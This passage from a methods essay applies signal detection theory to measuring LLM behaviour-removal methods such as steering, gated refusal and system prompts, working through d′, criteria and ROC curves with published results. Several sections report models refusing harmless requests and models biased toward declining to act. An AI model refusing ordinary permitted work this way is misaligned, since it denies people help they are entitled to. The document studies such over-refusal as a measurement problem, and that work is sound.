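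The formula for *d′* fails if a method suppresses the behavior on every target prompt or damages no ordinary response, since z(1) is infinite and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction replaces a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n* and a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases used to calculate that rate. Wixted explains the reasoning with the example of someone who recognizes 25 out of 25 old faces. This person would probably make a mistake eventually if shown more faces, but the true hit rate is probably also above 24/25, or 0.96. The correction therefore uses 0.98, halfway between 0.96 and 1.

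Another correction, the loglinear method, adds 0.5 each to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the numbers of signal and noise cases. Its advocates apply it to all results, even those without extreme rates. Stanislaw and Todorov cite evidence that it produces less biased estimates than the usual correction, but they use the usual one in their example because it is more common.

Neither correction can recover information that the test didn't collect. Suppose a method suppresses the behavior on every target prompt and has a false-alarm rate of 0.10. With 50 target prompts, the usual correction gives a hit rate of 0.99 and a *d′* of 3.61. With 500, it gives a hit rate of 0.999 and a *d′* of 4.37. A difference between two very high values of *d′* may therefore reflect only the number of prompts. Wixted advises redesigning a test that often produces extreme rates, for example by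 making it harder or adding more cases.

If both rates are 1, most researchers set *d′* to 0. A model that answers every prompt with gibberish would get this value, since its output no longer depends on the kind of prompt.

### Why one operating point is not enough

Many different curves pass through a single point. Method B's point, with H = 0.70 and FA = 0.10, lies on the normal curve with a *d′* of 1.81. It also fits an older account of detection, the high-threshold model, in which an observer either detects a signal with certainty or guesses. If *p* is the share of signals detected, then

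H = *p* + (1 − *p*) × FA

This is a straight line, and for method B *p* is 0.67. The line and the normal curve meet at B's own operating point but differ elsewhere. At a false-alarm rate of 0.30, the curve predicts a hit rate of 0.90 and the line predicts 0.77.

The indices also rank the methods differently. Method A has a *p* of 0.86, so it is better than B under the high-threshold model, but the two are equal on *d′* and B is better on H/FA. *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (Swets, 1986) shows that every index calculated from one pair of rates implies a curve of a particular shape, and is reliable only if real curves have that shape. For example, a constant H/FA of 7 implies a straight line from the origin that reaches a hit rate of 100% at a false-alarm rate of only 14%.

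Swets gave six common indices, including percent correct and *p*, the equivalent of a D grade because they imply straight or nearly straight ROC curves. Measured curves are usually bowed, as a National Academies chapter on detection experiments also reports. Swets gave *d′* a C because it gets the curve's general shape right but assumes equally wide distributions, which real data often contradict.

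Psychologists have tried to avoid the problem with an index called *A′*, which estimates the area under the curve from triangles drawn around a single point. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, sampled 40 of the 403 articles that cited *A′* or a related measure of bias. Of the 28 that used these measures to analyze data, 25 justified the choice on the grounds that the measures were "nonparametric" or made no assumptions about distributions. Macmillan and Creelman showed that *A′* does imply particular distributions, and that these change with the observer's performance. At low sensitivity *A′* behaves as if the distributions were logistic, a shape close to the normal, and at high sensitivity as if they were rectangular.

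A researcher who has several points can check the assumptions behind *d′*. If they hold, plotting z(H) against z(FA) gives a straight line with a slope of 1, and *d′* is the same at every point. The brain scan results are fairly close to this. Their *d′* is between 1.74 and 1.85 at three of the thresholds and 2.20 at the strictest, but the 2.20 is based on only two false alarms, and a third would have lowered it to 2.0. In an invented example from Stanislaw and Todorov, one subject's *d′* varies from 0.84 to 1.86 depending on the threshold, because the noise distribution is much wider than the signal distribution. A researcher who tested that subject at two thresholds could mistake the results for those of two people, one more than twice as sensitive as the other.

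## When does a removal method behave like a detector?

Some removal methods work like the observer in signal detection theory because they examine each prompt and either intervene or leave the model alone. Others, such as pruning and most forms of steering, alter the model in the same way for every prompt, so they make no decision that could be right or wrong. How much of the theory applies also depends on what researchers measure. For both kinds of method, they often report only how far an average score fell, which doesn't show how many responses changed.

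| Situation | H and FA | What moves along the curve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method decides for each prompt whether to act | Shares of target and ordinary prompts on which it acts | The decision threshold | A true ROC curve |
| The method acts on every prompt | Shares of target and ordinary prompts whose response has flipped | The strength | An ROC curve, if flipped responses stay flipped |
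| The test reports only average damage | No FA | The strength | A trade-off curve, without *d′* or *c* |

### Methods that decide whether to act

Refusal training is the most literal example of a removal method that behaves like a detector. If a developer trains a model to stop assisting with violence, a hit is a refusal of a dangerous request, and a false alarm is a refusal of a safe one, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. XSTest measures both rates, but only at one operating point, because a trained model has no visible threshold to adjust.

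Steering toward refusal normally adds the same vector to the activations for every prompt. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) points out that this can make a model refuse harmless requests too. Gated steering adds the vector only if a score computed from the prompt's activations exceeds an explicit threshold.

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to decide when to steer a model toward refusing a request and suggesting a safe alternative. Each layer has a refusal vector, which is the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refused minus the average on harmful prompts that it answered. For a new prompt, the gate computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the refusal vector at each layer, which is positive if the two point in broadly the same direction. The gate averages these similarities over all layers and turns steering on if the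 result is above 0.

They also tried four other thresholds and reported the hit rate and precision for each, where precision is the share of steered prompts that were harmful. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, are consistent with a test set of 1,345 harmful and 2,069 harmless prompts, so we can calculate the false-alarm rates. At a threshold of 0, for example, the gate switched on for 1,084 harmful prompts and 12 of the 2,069 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.006.

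| Threshold | H | FA | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 (by convention) |
| −0.1 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.806 | 0.006 | 3.4 |
| +0.1 | 0.593 | 0.0005 | 3.5 |
| +0.2 | 0.010 | 0 | 1.2 (after the usual correction) |

These five points lie on a true ROC curve, because the scores stay the same and only the threshold changes. One pass over the prompts is enough to draw the whole curve.

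The values of *d′* vary far too much for the equal-width model to hold. About 90% of the harmless prompts score between −0.1 and 0, while the harmful ones are spread over most of the range from −0.1 to +0.2. A *d′* from any one threshold would be a poor summary of this gate. The AUC is also uncertain, because there are no points between false-alarm rates of 0.006 and 0.901. It could be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.97, depending on the curve's path through that gap. Testing a few thresholds between −0.1 and 0 would narrow that range without new model runs.

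A fixed threshold can also make a useful gate look useless. When Kwon and colleagues took the score from a single layer, the gate on Qwen switched on for every prompt, harmful or harmless. The scores at that layer may still have separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, even though they were all above the threshold of 0. Checking this would require moving the threshold.

The false alarm rate here also depends on which ordinary prompts are tested. The total of 2,069 matches XSTest's 250 safe prompts plus two sets of mathematics problems. If that breakdown is right, most of the harmless prompts look nothing like a harmful request, and all 12 false alarms could have come from XSTest, which would make the rate there almost 5%. An earlier gate, CAST, did switch on for many of the mathematics problems, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, fell from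 74.6% to 0.4%.

A gate's ROC curve describes the decision to steer, which is only part of a method's effect. The steering may be too weak to change the response, or the model might have refused without it. When Kwon and colleagues raised the strength of the refusal vector on Llama from 0.5 to 2.0, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. A gated method has two settings, the gate's threshold and the steering strength, and a researcher should say which one a curve varies.

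Some methods are selective without ever making a yes-or-no decision. DSAS, from Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, calculates a number *h* between 0 and 1 for each token and replaces the activation *t* with

(1 − *h*) × *t* + *h* × (steered *t*)

In the main DSAS experiments, *h* is the estimated probability that the token belongs to toxic text, learned from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Averaging *h* over a prompt and applying a threshold would give an ROC curve for the gate, but DSAS doesn't use a threshold. AlphaSteer doesn't either. It multiplies each activation by a matrix fitted so that the result is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones. We have to evaluate methods like these by how the responses change as the strength increases, as we do for methods that aren't selective.

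### Methods that act on every prompt

Suppose we apply a method to the whole model and gradually raise its strength. The response to a given prompt stays essentially the same up to some strength and then flips. A flip means that the unwanted behavior disappears on a target prompt, or that the method wrongly suppresses or breaks the response to an ordinary prompt. The prompt's flip threshold, *T*, is the lowest strength at which the response flips.

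Now assume that a response, once flipped, stays flipped at every higher strength. The flipped prompts at strength *s* are then exactly those with *T* ≤ *s*, so

H(*s*) = share of target prompts with *T* ≤ *s*

FA(*s*) = share of ordinary prompts with *T* ≤ *s*

This has the same structure as an observer with a threshold on the evidence. A prompt that flips easily corresponds to a case with strong evidence, and raising the strength corresponds to lowering the criterion. Sweeping the strength therefore traces an ROC curve. Since the area under such a curve is the chance that a signal case outranks a noise case, it follows that

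AUC = the chance that a random target prompt flips before a random ordinary one

with ties counting as half. If three target prompts flip at strengths 1, 2 and 4, and three ordinary prompts flip at 3, 5 and 6, the target prompt flips first in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.89. A prompt that never flips in the range tested simply ranks last.

The ROC curve depends only on the order of the flips, so doubling every coefficient or taking its logarithm leaves the curve unchanged. It therefore doesn't matter that a steering coefficient has no common unit with a learning rate or a share of pruned neurons. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais et al., 2026) notes that a longer steering vector needs a smaller coefficient to move the activations equally far, so it can look more efficient for reasons unrelated to its direction. Bodin and colleagues scale all their vectors to the same length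 to avoid this, but an ROC curve would be the same with or without the scaling.

### The dose-response model

Medicine has a close precedent in radiotherapy, where a higher dose controls more tumors but also injures more healthy tissue. *Employing the therapeutic operating characteristic (TOC) graph for individualised dose prescription* (Hoffmann, Huizenga and Kaanders, 2013) plots the probability of tumor control against the probability of a complication as the dose varies, and credits the idea to Moore and Mendelsohn in the 1970s. *Physiological random processes in precision cancer therapy* draws the same kind of curve for drug doses and calls it the therapeutic analog of the ROC curve.

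Hoffmann and colleagues compared three radiation plans for one prostate cancer patient, using models fitted to earlier clinical data. The first plan had an 83% chance of controlling the tumor and a 25% chance of bowel complications. The second, with better-shaped beams, had the same chance of control but a 13% chance of complications. A further optimized version raised the chance of control to 87% and left the chance of complications at 13%. Scaling the dose up and down gave a curve for each plan, and the areas under the curves were 0.87, 0.91 and 0.93. The curves didn't cross, so the ranking held at every dose. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the area as a measure of "therapeutic power" by analogy with diagnostic radiology, an analogy that becomes exact with flip thresholds.

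Pharmacologists summarize a drug with two doses. The ED50 is the dose that produces the desired effect in half of the subjects, and the TD50 is the dose that produces a toxic effect in half. For a removal method, they become the strengths that flip half of the target prompts and half of the ordinary prompts. Suppose that the logarithms of the flip thresholds are normally distributed in both groups, with the same standard deviation σ. Then

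H(*s*) = Φ(ln(*s*/ED50)/σ)

FA(*s*) = Φ(ln(*s*/TD50)/σ)

Applying z to both rates and subtracting cancels the strength:

*d′* = ln(TD50/ED50)/σ

The criterion is ln(*m*/*s*)/σ, where *m* is the geometric mean of ED50 and TD50. Of the two measures, only the criterion depends on the strength, *s*.

With an ED50 of 2, a TD50 of 8 and a σ of 0.8, *d′* is 1.386/0.8 = 1.73, and the AUC is 0.89. Here are three points on the curve:

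| Strength | H | FA | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 | +0.87 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.50 | −0.87 |

The ratio TD50/ED50, which pharmacologists call the therapeutic index, isn't enough to determine sensitivity. The ratio is 4 in this example, but *d′* would be 3.47 if σ were 0.4 and 0.87 if σ were 1.6. A method that flips half the ordinary prompts at four times the strength needed for half the target prompts may be very selective or hardly selective, depending on how much the strength needed varies within each group.

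Other dose-response curves give slightly different formulas. *Segmented jaw‐locking in IMRT for upper thoracic esophageal cancer*, a radiotherapy planning study, uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. If both groups of prompts followed logistic curves with equal slopes, the odds of a hit divided by the odds of a false alarm would be the same at every strength, and this ratio could replace *d′*. If the spreads differ, neither measure is constant. The AUC has the same meaning in all these cases.

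### Do flipped responses stay flipped?

Bodin and colleagues measured flip thresholds directly. In one half of their experiment, they steered two models with 8 billion parameters toward refusal at every whole-number strength up to 8 and recorded the lowest strength at which each harmless prompt drew a coherent refusal. They used 100 harmless prompts each from XSTest, a similar set called OR-Bench, and Alpaca, which contains everyday instructions. With a vector built from seven safety datasets, the median flip thresholds were:

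| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A developer who wanted the model to refuse only harmful requests would count all three sets as ordinary prompts. On Tülu, a strength of 3 makes the model refuse at least half of the XSTest prompts it would otherwise answer, but fewer than half of the Alpaca prompts, so using Alpaca alone would give a lower false-alarm rate.

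The overall refusal rates fit the assumption that flipped responses stay flipped. With one of the vectors, Tülu's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 16% without steering to 50% at strength 2, 98% at strength 4, and 100% at strengths 6 and 8. But 28% of the responses at strength 8 also degenerated into repetition.

Other results suggest that the assumption can fail. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 on a range of personas and found that, as the coefficient increased, the steered trait usually strengthened and then weakened, while coherence fell throughout. If a flip means that the response shows a new trait, many prompts would flip and later flip back.

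*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains part of this pattern with a proof in a simplified language model. As steering gets stronger, the overall probability of the steered concept rises along an S-shaped curve, while the probability of most individual tokens rises and then falls. Experiments on eleven models showed both patterns, with some exceptions. A test for one particular word may therefore show a reversal while the concept is still becoming more likely.

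They also prove that at extreme strengths a transformer's output no longer depends on the prompt. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), which compares steering's dose-response curve between contexts, notes that this erases the differences such a comparison relies on. The effect on an ROC curve depends on the scoring rule. If any broken response counts as a flip, both H and FA approach 1, which is where an ROC curve should end. If only coherent refusals count, both rates fall back toward 0 and the curve turns back toward the origin.

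The broader rule fits the definition of a false alarm, which includes broken responses. It also gives a flip threshold to prompts whose responses degenerate before the model gives a coherent refusal. In Bodin and colleagues' full experiment, which steered models both toward and away from refusal, responses degenerated first on 2% to 3% of prompts with the vector from seven datasets, and on 41% with one poorly chosen vector. However, the broader rule also counts gibberish on a target prompt as a success, so researchers should report how often this occurs.

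Scoring each response as either intact or flipped loses little information if few responses fall in between. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that steered answers tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. This scoring can be more misleading for yes-or-no questions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that a model reduced to random guessing will change about half of its answers on a balanced set of such questions. In its experiments, steering in an unrelated direction approached a flip rate of about 50%. A guessing model will also give the original answer half of the time, so its responses can flip back and forth as the steering strength increases.

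The total number of flipped prompts can rise even if some prompts flip back. If a method flips 40 of 100 target prompts at a low strength and 70 at a high one, the 70 may include all of the original 40, or 10 of those may have flipped back while 40 others flipped for the first time. The curve of H against FA would be the same in both cases, but in the second case the area under it would no longer be the chance that a target prompt flips before a non-target prompt.

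To test the assumption, a researcher has to run every prompt at every strength, including strengths above the prompt's first flip, and record the results for each prompt. The main figure to report is the share of flipped prompts that return to their original response at some higher strength. Random token sampling will cause some reversals by itself, so the researcher should either turn it off or run each strength twice to see how often responses change when the strength doesn't. Bodin and colleagues turned sampling off and generated responses above the first flip, so their experiment produced the kind of data this check needs.

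It also helps to draw a second curve that counts every prompt flipped at or below each strength. In the example with reversals, this curve counts 80 prompts at the high strength, while only 70 are flipped at that strength itself. If the gap between the two curves is small, the ROC interpretation is a good approximation. If it is large, the observed points are still real operating points, but the researcher should treat them only as a trade-off curve. The second curve can't replace the observed one, because no single strength suppresses the behavior on all 80 prompts.

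Unlearning and fine-tuning require a separate training run for each strength, and random differences between runs may flip some responses back. Repeating the training at one strength would show how often this happens. A system prompt has only one operating point, so its responses can't be compared across strengths.

### When the damage is an average

Many studies measure collateral loss as a fall in MMLU or a rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. These figures are amounts of damage, but a false-alarm rate (FA) is a share of cases, so they cannot be used as FA in the formulas for *d′* and *c*. For example, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 10.66 to 11.02 after one form of steering with DSAS.

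An MMLU loss is the percentage of answers a method broke minus the percentage it corrected, so it can differ from the false-alarm rate. When PINT lowered MMLU accuracy on LLAMA-3-70B by 0.2 points, it may have broken 0.2% of the answers and corrected none, or it may have broken 5% and corrected 4.8%. The MMLU score would be the same in both cases, but the false-alarm rate would be about 25 times higher in the second.

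Average damage can also appear before any response flips. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for their simplified model that, at small steering strengths, the loss in next-token prediction grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the loss. Such a weak intervention may make every text slightly harder to predict without changing any answer on a test. The same average loss could come from ruining a few responses and leaving the rest unchanged.

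Some comparisons still work because they need only the order of the results. On Gemma 2 2B, a steering method called CAA reduced toxicity to 4.51%, with a perplexity of 15.52 and an MMLU score of 51.79%. A version of DSAS that learns the gate and the steering together reached 1.64%, 15.40 and 52.10%. The second operating point dominates the first because it is better on all three measures, whatever their scales. On Qwen 2.5 7B, adding DSAS to CAA lowered toxicity from 14.19% to 9.79% and perplexity from 11.12 to 11.02, but MMLU accuracy fell from 73.05% to 73.02%. Because of that tiny drop, the combination does not dominate CAA alone.

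A frontier also survives, since it consists of the points that no other point dominates. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues base their main comparison on frontiers obtained by sweeping the global strength.

The area under a trade-off curve depends on the scale of the damage axis. In an invented example, a model's perplexity starts at 10 and may rise to a limit of 40. Method A suppresses 20% of the target behavior until perplexity reaches 20, and 80% from there to the limit. Method B suppresses 55% throughout. On an ordinary perplexity axis, A's average height is (10 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.80)/30 = 0.60, which is higher than B's 0.55. On a logarithmic axis, perplexities of 10 to 20 take up as much space as 20 to 40, so A's average falls to 0.50, below B's. Researchers use both scales, since the logarithm of perplexity is the loss that training minimizes. The area is therefore meaningful only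 if the researcher states the scale and the range, and it isn't the chance that a target prompt flips first.

Counting changes in individual answers can give a false-alarm rate from a test like MMLU. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) separates answers that went from right to wrong from those that went from wrong to right, then subtracts the number expected by chance. By its calculation, if accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, this correction lowers a raw forgetting rate of 10% to about 6%.

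Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,200 four-option questions correctly. If all 300 wrong answers were guesses, and three-quarters of guesses are wrong, then the model guessed on 400 questions and got 100 of them right by luck. It knew the answers to the other 800. Applying a removal method then changes 115 answers from right to wrong and 75 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 3.3 percentage points.

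If the altered model guesses afresh on the same 400 questions, we should expect 75 of the 100 lucky answers to become wrong and 75 of the 300 wrong answers to become right. Chance therefore accounts for all of the improvements and for 75 of the 115 losses. The remaining 40 are answers that the model knew and now gets wrong, which gives a false-alarm rate of 40/800, or 5%. (If the model now guesses on every question it has forgotten, it will still get a quarter of those right, so the share of forgotten answers is closer to 6.7%.)

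Real improvements should be counted separately from broken answers. If 95 answers had improved instead of 75, accuracy would have fallen by only 1.7 points, but the method would have broken just as many answers. Subtracting the 20 real improvements from the 40 broken answers would hide some of the broken answers, as the average does.

After a mild intervention, the model will tend to repeat its old guesses, so the assumption that it guesses afresh is probably too strong and the calculation subtracts too much. Researchers can estimate chance better by shuffling the answer options and asking the original model again, which shows how many of its correct answers were unstable before the intervention. If they keep the individual answers as well as the average score, they can also repeat the count at each strength to find every question's flip threshold and run the same check for reversals.

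## Do prompts, steering and training change sensitivity or only the criterion?

Five studies from 2026 measured how interventions changed a model's hits and false alarms. In most of their experiments, the interventions shifted the criterion more than the sensitivity. The model is the observer in these studies. Refusing a request, using a tool or declaring a hazard counts as a "yes", and the signal cases are those where "yes" is the correct response.

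If an intervention moves only the criterion, the model stays on the same ROC curve. Any other method that moves the criterion equally far would have the same effect, so there would be little reason to prefer one to another.

To say whether the criterion or the sensitivity moved more, we need a common scale. Let *h* be the change in z(H) and *f* the change in z(FA). Then

change in *d′* = *h* − *f*

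change in *c* = −(*h* + *f*)/2

The factor of a half makes changes in *c* look small, so it is fairer to compare the change in *d′* with twice the change in *c*. Twice the change in *c* is larger in magnitude whenever hits and false alarms rise or fall together (*h* and *f* have the same sign).

### System prompts

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. The prompts form eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. A vague prompt from the refusal family reads "Be safety-first when responding." Explicit prompts state which requests to refuse, and the clearest ones also state what to do in doubtful cases.

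Ten open-weight models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

Prompt family affected the criterion much more than the sensitivity. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured this with partial η², the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by other factors. It was 0.286 for *c* and 0.080 for *d′*. All 13 models had a lower criterion with the refusal prompts (mean 0.302) than with the answering prompts (mean 0.553). The difference of 0.25 is 0.50 on the common scale. By comparison, *d′* was 2.46 with the answering prompts and 2.25 with the evidence prompts, and most other differences in *d′* between families were not significant.

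Clearer prompts also lowered the criterion, with no reliable change in *d′*. The last two columns give the rates that the average values imply:

| Clarity | *c* | *d′* | H | FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit, with a rule for doubtful cases | 0.363 | 2.41 | 80% | 5.8% |

The false-alarm rate rose even though some of the clearest prompts included warnings against refusing harmless requests. The prompts' effects are modest compared with the differences between models, which had a partial η² of 0.914 for *d′*, so a developer who wants better discrimination would gain far more by changing the model than by rewording the prompt.

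Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated each model's ROC curve from its average *d′* over the prompt families, using a formula that assumes the distributions are equally wide. They didn't measure the curves by sweeping a threshold, so they can't tell whether that assumption holds. If it doesn't, a shift of the criterion alone could look like a change in sensitivity or hide a real one.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary models, GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each. When they restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, prompt family still explained more of the variation in the criterion (0.215) than in *d′* (0.060), so the main result doesn't depend on the unequal samples. But only 8 of those requests were unsafe, too few to rank the proprietary models by *d′*.

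The scoring is a more serious weakness. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified each response without seeing the request, and a human who checked 105 responses agreed with its final labels on 68.6%. Any response other than a refusal counted as a "no", so a model that met a dangerous request with a safe alternative or a clarifying question scored a miss, although many developers would prefer that response. The clarification prompts raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, and some of those questions may have been good responses that lowered the measured *d′*.

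### A blank image

Attaching a blank white image to a request can change how readily a model refuses. The image contains no information about whether the request is harmful, so there is no obvious way for it to improve the model's judgment. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached such an image to 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests from OR-Bench. They tested 17 open models that accept images, some with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all.

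The blank image clearly moved the criterion in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model refuse more in ten and less in seven. Sensitivity showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three. Hits and false alarms moved in the same direction in 19 settings, so the criterion changed more than *d′* on the common scale in all but three. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image, while filler text of the same length mostly had a much weaker effect or the opposite one.

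We can calculate *d′* and *c* from the published refusal rates. Three models show how different the cases are:

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | 1.11 → 1.12 | 0.25 → 1.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | 1.54 → 1.21 | −0.52 → −1.25 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | 1.75 → 1.02 | 0.92 → 1.22 |

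LLaVA shows an almost pure criterion shift. The image halved its refusals of harmful requests but also removed most of its needless refusals, and *d′* stayed the same. Pixtral also refused about half as many harmful requests with the image, but its needless refusals rose slightly. The criterion rose in both models, but only Pixtral became much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A test of only harmful requests would have shown much the same failure in both.

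Zhang and colleagues tested many more requests than Gupta and Tanwisuth did on the proprietary models, and a second judge model agreed with the first on 95.3% of answers. But they too have only one operating point per condition, so some of the smaller changes in *d′*, including the three increases, could come from distributions of unequal width.

### A scale of evidence

In these two studies, the evidence is hidden inside the model, and the criterion depends on which requests are in the test. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built FLIPACT, a test in which a rule fixes the amount of evidence in every question. Each question describes a physical state and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise.

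The rule gives the state a number *v*, which is 0 when everything is normal, and the tool a number *m* for the change it makes. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer to normal it brings the state:

Δ*U* = |*v*| − |*v* + *m*|

The correct answer is "Yes" if Δ*U* is above 0. A very dry room has a *v* of −2 and a humidifier has an *m* of +2, so Δ*U* is 2 − 0 = 2. In a dangerously wet room, where *v* is +3, the same humidifier gives 3 − 5 = −2, so the answer is "No". Many of the 1,880 questions come in such pairs, so a model can't get both right from the humidifier's effect alone. Language models estimated the tools' properties, but every answer was calculated with the rule.

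Dong and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(Δ*U* − τ)</sup>)

The slope, *a*, measures sensitivity, because a steeper curve means that the answers depend more strongly on the evidence. The criterion, τ, is the level of evidence at which the fitted curve reaches 50%. A positive τ means that the model answers "Yes" less readily than the rule warrants.

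The measured answers don't follow a smooth curve. Among the 21 models with the best-determined crossing points, the median rate of "Yes" was 13% to 17% when the tool would make things worse, whether slightly or badly, and 43% to 52% when it would help. It was 40% when the tool would overshoot and leave the state no better. The answers apparently depended on whether the tool pushed in the right direction, and mostly not on how far. In nine of the 21 models, the rate of "Yes" never reached 50%, so τ is an extrapolation for those models. τ also behaves almost exactly like *c* divided by *d′*, so a rise in sensitivity moves τ toward 0 even if *c* doesn't change.

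The evidence for *a* as a measure of sensitivity is stronger. Across 18 models, *a* correlated at about 0.7 with *d′* on three of four other tests of whether to act. The crossing point did not consistently predict *c* on those tests, so a developer can't measure a model's criterion on one test and assume it holds on another.

### A preference for "No"

Of the 21 models, 18 had a positive τ. They may have required strong evidence before using a tool, or they may have been biased toward the word "No". Dong and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by reversing the question for 16 models. For example, they asked "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" meant using the tool.

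A demand for strong evidence makes a model reluctant to act under both wordings. A preference for "No" makes it reluctant under the original wording and eager under the reversed one. If τ<sub>d</sub> is the threshold on the evidence and *b* is the preference for "No", then

τ (original) = τ<sub>d</sub> + *b*

τ (reversed) = τ<sub>d</sub> − *b*

The average of the two crossing points is therefore τ<sub>d</sub>, and half their difference is *b*. Two models that looked equally cautious turned out to be quite different:

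| Model | τ, original | τ, reversed | τ<sub>d</sub> | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-27b | +2.50 | +3.10 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |

Gemma was reluctant to use the tool however the question was put. GLM answered "No" to nearly everything, and without that habit it would have been slightly too willing to act. Three Qwen3.5 models were like GLM, and the other 12 models stayed cautious after the correction. (The most extreme values lie outside the range of the evidence, so their sign is more reliable than their size.)

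The same ambiguity affects any removal test with yes-or-no answers. A method that reduces sycophantic agreement on such questions may only make the model say "No". Reversing the questions is an easy way to check.

### Steering

Dong and colleagues also used FLIPACT to find a steering vector for the criterion. They trained a simple classifier to predict a model's own "Yes" and "No" answers from its activations, and took the direction the classifier relied on. They then added this vector to five models on When2Call, a test in which a model must choose whether to call a tool, ask for more information, answer directly or say that it can't answer.

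The criterion moved toward calling the tool in all five models. The largest shift was in Mistral-Small-24B, which went from calling the tool 37% of the time to 55% as *c* fell from 0.39 to −0.13. The smallest was in phi-4, where *c* fell by 0.03, and that shift disappeared when the strength was chosen on one half of the questions and the shift was measured on the other half.

These results can't show that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged, because Dong and colleagues discarded any strength that moved *d′* more than 25% from its original value before they measured the shift. For phi-4, whose *d′* on When2Call is about 1.8, the limit allowed a loss of 0.45, far larger than the change in its criterion. When they tried the vector on four more tests, Mistral had no acceptable strength on two of them.

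The vector is also less specific than the five models suggest. In a larger group of 16 models, the vector moved 11 significantly toward acting, but only four passed every check. One check required the shift to be at least three times as large as with control vectors of the same length. Another required at least half of the shift to remain after removing the parts of the vector related to refusal, sycophancy and general engagement.

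In a much smaller experiment, steering seems to have destroyed sensitivity. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) steered a vision-language model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The test had 37 unsafe buildings and 28 others. The original model flagged only ten of the unsafe buildings and none of the others, which gave a *c* of 1.35 and a *d′* of 1.52. Adding a fear vector, derived from emotional scenes without damaged buildings, raised the number of hits to 28. Happiness vectors and random vectors had no significant effect.

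Fear steering lowered *c* by 1.515 and *d′* by 0.493. We can infer from these figures that false alarms rose from none to ten. The fall in the criterion is large, but the fall in *d′* may be due to the small sample. If the original model had raised one false alarm, its *d′* would have been 1.03, the same as after steering.

Subtracting the fear vector made the model stop calling any building unsafe. With no hits and no false alarms, the loglinear correction gives a *d′* of about −0.1 however well the model can distinguish safe from unsafe buildings in the photographs. The measured drop of 1.63 in *d′* is therefore a floor effect and doesn't show that the model lost its sensitivity. The steered model might still have given the "unsafe" label a higher probability for the unsafe buildings than for the others, which Zhou could have checked. The result is weak evidence against the idea that steering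 mainly moves the criterion.

The opposite problem, a ceiling, affects the study with the most steering vectors. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, derived 11 vectors from different kinds of prompt that a model should decline, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. Many pairs of vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, so they point in clearly different directions. Yet all 11 led to much the same refusals of both kinds of prompt at high strength. These are the lowest and highest rates among the 11 vectors on Gemma-2-9B, with 100 prompts of each kind:

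| Strength | Refusals of prompts to decline | Refusals of benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

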